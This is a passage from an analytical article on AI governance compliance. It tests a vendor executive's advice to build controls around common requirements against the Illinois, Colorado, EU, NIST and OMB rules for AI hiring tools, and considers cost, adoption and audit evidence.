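The NYU center grants that fifty sets of rules make compliance hard for companies working nationally, but objects that Trump's order offers no coherent federal framework to replace the state laws and leaves companies in legal uncertainty. The state laws also protect individuals. If Colorado cannot require an impact assessment and no federal law does, a rejected applicant may never find out that the software underrates people like her. Schneier on Security adds that both parties have reasons to want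 states to protect consumers from large technology companies.

A federal statute with real duties would address much of both complaints, so the harder disagreement is over whether states could go further. Letting them do so would still leave companies facing differences between states, while barring them would limit protection to what Congress had agreed on, even after the technology changed.

Trustible's newsletter criticized preempting state AI laws without a federal replacement. Its argument against the moratorium depended on the expectation that Congress would not regulate AI, so that argument is compatible with supporting a national law that contains safeguards. The company's claim that enterprises want clearer liability would even favour such a law. The newsletter did not discuss whether states should be free to go further than a national law.

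## Kierce's advice to build governance around common requirements

A company that uses AI can't wait for Congress and the states to settle who makes the rules. In an interview with Unite.AI, a news site about AI, Kierce advised that because federal and state rules are both unsettled, a company should build its governance programme around the requirements most of them share, and map each new law onto controls it already has. A control is a concrete measure inside the company, such as a review before launch.

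Kierce lists six shared requirements: inventory, transparency, accountability, risk assessment, human oversight and documentation. For an employer that screens job applicants with a vendor's tool, an inventory is a list of the AI systems it uses and the purpose of each. Transparency means telling applicants that AI plays a part in the decision. Accountability means naming the person responsible for the tool. Risk assessment means working out whom the tool could harm, how badly and how often. Human oversight means that a trained person can overrule the tool's rankings. Documentation means keeping records that let an outsider check the other five.

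### One hiring tool under four sets of rules

Illinois is a good test because its law on AI in employment, HB 3773, took effect on 1 January 2026. The table compares it with OMB's memo M-25-21, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, which classes recruitment tools as high-risk.

| Requirement | M-25-21 (agencies) | Illinois HB 3773 | EU AI Act | NIST AI RMF (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
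| Inventory | Public list, updated at least yearly | No duty | No duty for most private employers | Keep an inventory |
| Transparency | Publish the inventory | Give notice of AI in employment decisions | Tell applicants and affected workers | Examine and document transparency risks |
| Accountability | Chief AI officer and governance board | No named role, but the employer is liable for discrimination | Vendor's quality system sets out responsibilities | Define roles and responsibilities |
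| Risk assessment | Impact assessment and test before launch | No prescribed steps | Vendor manages risks, employer monitors the tool | Match the effort to the organisation's risk tolerance |
| Human oversight | Human review and appeal, where appropriate | No duty | Employer assigns trained people with authority | Define and document oversight |
| Documentation | Written impact assessment | Only in draft rules | Vendor's technical file, employer's logs | Document risks, tests and decisions |

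Of the laws compared, Illinois's specifies the fewest requirements. It makes an employer liable if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect, and it bans the use of zip codes as a stand-in for protected characteristics such as race. But it does not "prescribe affirmative steps" for preventing discrimination, according to *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment*, an alert from the law firm Foley & Lardner. It requires notice but does not specify the form or content, according to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment on Draft AI Employment*. In June 2026, the state was still taking comments on rules that would do so. An earlier draft of the rules also covered record-keeping, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

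If Illinois repealed HB 3773, only transparency would lose an explicit legal basis. That is weak support for Kierce's approach, because the other five requirements already have no explicit basis in AI law for an employer that hires only in Illinois. The memo binds agencies, and the NIST framework is voluntary. Risk assessment would keep an indirect basis, because federal and state law would still forbid discrimination in hiring and an employer needs some way to detect it. An employer that also recruits in the EU would still have its own duties there for transparency, human oversight and documentation. Accountability and risk assessment would fall mainly on the vendor, and no law in the table would require a private employer to keep an inventory.

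On 14 May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law, which had not yet taken effect. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) reports that the new law drops the requirements for an impact assessment, a written risk management policy and an annual review. From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* will require deployers to give notice before using a covered tool, explain its role after an adverse decision, offer human review where commercially reasonable, and keep records for three years.

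So Colorado and the EU put the same three requirements on the employer itself. Kierce's other three are mostly steps a company must take to meet them. For example, an employer can't give notice of a tool it doesn't know it has. Arnold & Porter advises deployers to begin with an inventory, although the Colorado act doesn't require one. Kierce's list is therefore more useful as a work plan than as a description of what the laws have in common.

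### What a shared control leaves out

A general policy of telling applicants about AI would not meet the Colorado act. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the employer must describe in plain language the decision and the AI tool's role in it. It must also give the applicant a simple way to ask for the tool's name, version number and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. An employer with a transparency control would still miss this requirement if it had never asked its vendor for version numbers.

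Differences in definitions are harder to notice. Under OMB's test, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision. Under Colorado's, the output need only be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. A score that counts for a tenth of a shortlisting decision could meet Colorado's test but not OMB's. Colorado's definition also covers older scoring software not sold as AI, so a company whose inventory lists only "AI systems" may omit tools the act covers. *Forrester's Drowning In Rules* describes each state as creating its own compliance regime, definitions and penalties.

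The best reply to this comes from a paper by one of Trustible's competitors. *The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) separates a control from its "configuration", the particular tasks that a law or a use case adds to it. In the paper's example, a company runs one process for fairness testing, and New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools adds the task of calculating whether the tool selects some groups at lower rates than others. On this view, the Colorado deadline is part of the notice control's configuration and doesn't require a new programme.

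Eisenberg and his colleagues, who all worked for Credo AI, merged more than 100 controls into 41 and compared these with Colorado's 2024 law. The controls matched 13 of the 14 requirements the team counted. The exception was a duty to disclose discrimination after discovering it, so the team added a forty-second control for reporting incidents. The result supports Kierce's claim that a company can comply with a new law with few additions to its existing governance, but no independent assessor had checked whether a company using these controls would comply. Colorado repealed the law fourteen months later.

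The mappings also need updating as laws change. On 25 March 2026, Gartner's product listing *Trustible Responsible AI Governance* (2026) advertised mappings to more than ten frameworks, including the Colorado law that the state replaced seven weeks later.

Colorado's act already accounts for some overlap with federal law. A lender that sends the notice federal credit law requires doesn't have to send a second one if the first includes the information Colorado requires. Hospitals and other bodies covered by the federal health privacy law are exempt from most of the act, except when they use AI in employment decisions. A hospital therefore has to sort its AI tools by use, as Kierce recommends.

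### Laws that pull in different directions

Some state laws that seem to conflict differ only in strictness. Texas requires both intent and an adverse outcome before it treats an AI system as discriminatory, while Illinois also forbids unintentional discrimination. An employer in both states can follow the Illinois standard in both. California lets people opt out of automated decisions and Colorado doesn't, but a company can offer the choice in both states.

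Other conflicts are harder. On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal consumer protection law may override even Colorado's narrower act. The statement extends the deception theory in Trump's December order to Colorado's liability rules, which the commission thinks pressure developers to alter accurate outputs. If a court accepted this, a vendor that adjusted its hiring tool to protect an employer in Colorado could be violating federal law, and it couldn't use a list of common requirements to decide which authority to obey. Arnold & Porter advises developers to record a legitimate, disclosed reason for every change to a model's outputs, and companies to keep preparing for January.

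Documentation can also conflict with privacy. Trustible described an example in May 2025, when a judge in the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including logs that users had asked it to delete. Trustible thought the order was far too broad because it violated the privacy principle of keeping only necessary data. A company that keeps detailed records of its hiring tool has a milder version of this problem because those records contain applicants' data.

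Leader's Edge (2025), an insurance magazine, quotes an adviser whose client, an insurer, abandoned an underwriting tool that complied with federal fair lending law but breached three state AI rules. Another client, a healthcare company, had to program its recruiting system differently for different states. The adviser could not give details because of confidentiality, so readers cannot tell whether the rules contradicted one another or the insurer judged the strictest one too expensive to follow.

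Kierce's method can't resolve a real contradiction between requirements, but it can help a company see early which tools are affected, because the inventory records where each tool operates and the documentation shows how it works. The company still has to take legal advice and decide what to do.

### The cost of doing more than the law requires

A company that follows all six requirements in Illinois does far more than the state's AI law requires. This extra work is a burden, especially for small employers. Reed Smith's *Colorado AI Act delayed, further revisions likely* reported that businesses were struggling to prepare for Colorado's 2024 law even after almost two years' notice, and predicted that human resources departments would be the most affected.

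Kierce warned in 2024 about the cost of retrofitting governance later. In Colorado, however, companies that held off on impact assessments saved money, because the requirement was removed before it took effect. In April 2026, the law firm Cooley's alert *State AI Laws* (2026) still advised companies to prepare for Colorado's 2024 law. That advice was sound under the law as it stood, but it was out of date twenty days later.

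The stronger answer, which Kierce doesn't appear to have given, comes from the liability rules. Complying with the new Colorado act is no defence to a discrimination claim, so an employer that sends every notice on time can still lose a case under the state's older anti-discrimination law. The employer also can't pass the risk to the vendor, because the act voids most contract terms in which one party agrees to cover the other's liability for its own discrimination. Testing the tool may be the cheapest protection left, even though the act no longer requires an impact assessment.

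Some states now reward such work. Connecticut lets courts treat voluntary bias testing as a mitigating factor. Modulos, which also sells governance software, reports in *Global standards for AI governance* (2026) that Texas gives a defence to companies that follow a recognised framework. In Colorado, however, an employer that finds bias and doesn't correct it is probably worse off than one that never tested. The state normally gives violators 60 days to fix a violation, but its attorney general can skip that period if the violation was knowing, and penalties run up to $20,000 per violation.

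Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) projects that effective governance technology could cut regulatory expenses by 20%. This forecast is about the technology, so it doesn't show that doing more than the law requires pays for itself.

### Does governance put more AI into use?

Kierce told CHAI that organisations with structured governance "often dramatically increase the number of use cases they’re able to deploy", but gave no figures. His co-founder Andrew Gamino-Cheong described how this might happen. Many governance teams already have privacy and security protections but don't realise that these address AI risks, so every proposal goes through a long intake form. Once the team has matched its protections to the risks, he said, twenty apparent problems may shrink to two or three, and the next similar proposal goes through faster.

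The mechanism is plausible, and it's the same mapping that Kierce recommends for new laws. But it speeds up a review that governance itself introduced. Kierce acknowledged in the same interview that a hospital system may have hundreds or thousands of use cases and only a handful of people to review them. His solution is to combine automation with human expertise, which is what Trustible sells.

Evidence suggests that the kind of governance matters. In a March 2026 OneTrust podcast, Bryan McGowan of the accounting firm KPMG said that rigid, one-size-fits-all governance had produced a backlog of stalled use cases, and he recommended a more flexible framework. OneTrust competes with Trustible, but McGowan's account is still an admission that governance can slow adoption.

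Other support for the claim is mostly marketing. Carahsoft's *How Trustible Helps Agencies Get AI Governance Done, Starting Day One* promises agencies that the software will cut the time to put a use case into operation "from weeks or days to hours". The software company SAS argues in *AI governance isn’t a constraint, it’s your competitive advantage* (2025) that clear rules shorten debates over whether to launch and help teams catch faults before they become expensive. A fair test would compare approvals before and after a governance programme began, and include similar organisations without one, because the companies that adopt governance may be the ones already planning to use more AI. Kierce's claim is reasonable as a description of some clients, but he hasn't shown that governance caused the increase.

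### Audit-ready evidence by 2026

Kierce also expected enforcement to tighten, so companies would need audit-ready evidence by 2026. Audit-ready records are complete enough to hand to a regulator or auditor without rebuilding them first.

Gartner agreed in February 2026, saying "regulators now expect" audit-ready documentation. The prediction is most accurate for federal suppliers, because agencies needed evidence from them to meet OMB's April 2026 deadline for high-impact AI. Illinois employers also became liable for discriminatory AI in January 2026, and an employer facing a complaint would want records of what its tool did.

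State enforcement has otherwise moved more slowly than Kierce predicted. Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. Its replacement will require records that demonstrate compliance, which is close to what he had in mind, but only for decisions made from January 2027. The state budgeted $46,190 and 40% of one employee's time to implement it in the first year. Illinois was still writing its notice rules in mid-2026. IAPP's *A View from DC* pointed out that executives could cite Trump's December 2025 order, whatever its actual force, as a signal that the legal risk of AI was waning.

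Some companies did begin to need evidence in 2026, mainly because of federal contracts and ordinary discrimination law, not a general tightening of AI enforcement. Kierce was at least a year early for private employers in Colorado.

### Law firms and competitors

Several law firms give similar advice. In response to the December order, Reed Smith told companies to "stay the course on compliance, strengthen AI governance", and Steptoe told general counsels they still had to manage AI risk. Katten's *AI governance remains critical despite political pendulum swings* went further and called governance a "mandatory compliance function right now". That is too strong for the Illinois employer, whose only explicit duty under the state's AI law is to give notice.

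The firms have no governance software to sell, so their agreement is some evidence for the advice, though they do earn fees from anxious clients. They tend to start from a particular law and work out what it requires, while Kierce starts from the controls. A company probably needs both methods, because his keeps the programme stable when a law changes and theirs identifies details like the 30-day deadline.

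Kierce's competitors agree with him almost completely. Modulos' *AI governance frameworks compared* (2024) recommends running one set of controls and mapping the evidence to each framework. ModelOp's chief executive argues in *Pete Foley* (2025) that companies shouldn't wait for a single national standard. These companies sell much the same product, so their agreement reflects the market more than it shows that the advice is right.

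Other sources give better evidence of the overlap. In *Global AI Governance Overview*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2025) analysed more than 40 regulatory documents from the EU, American states and Asia, and identified controls that several of them share. NIST has also published a crosswalk between its own framework and ISO 42001, a voluntary international standard for managing AI. One NIST item, on setting the level of risk management, matches three ISO clauses, so even two voluntary frameworks on the same subject don't line up one to one. According to Modulos' *AI Governance Taxonomy*, a company moving on from ISO 42001 can keep at most 50% of its controls.
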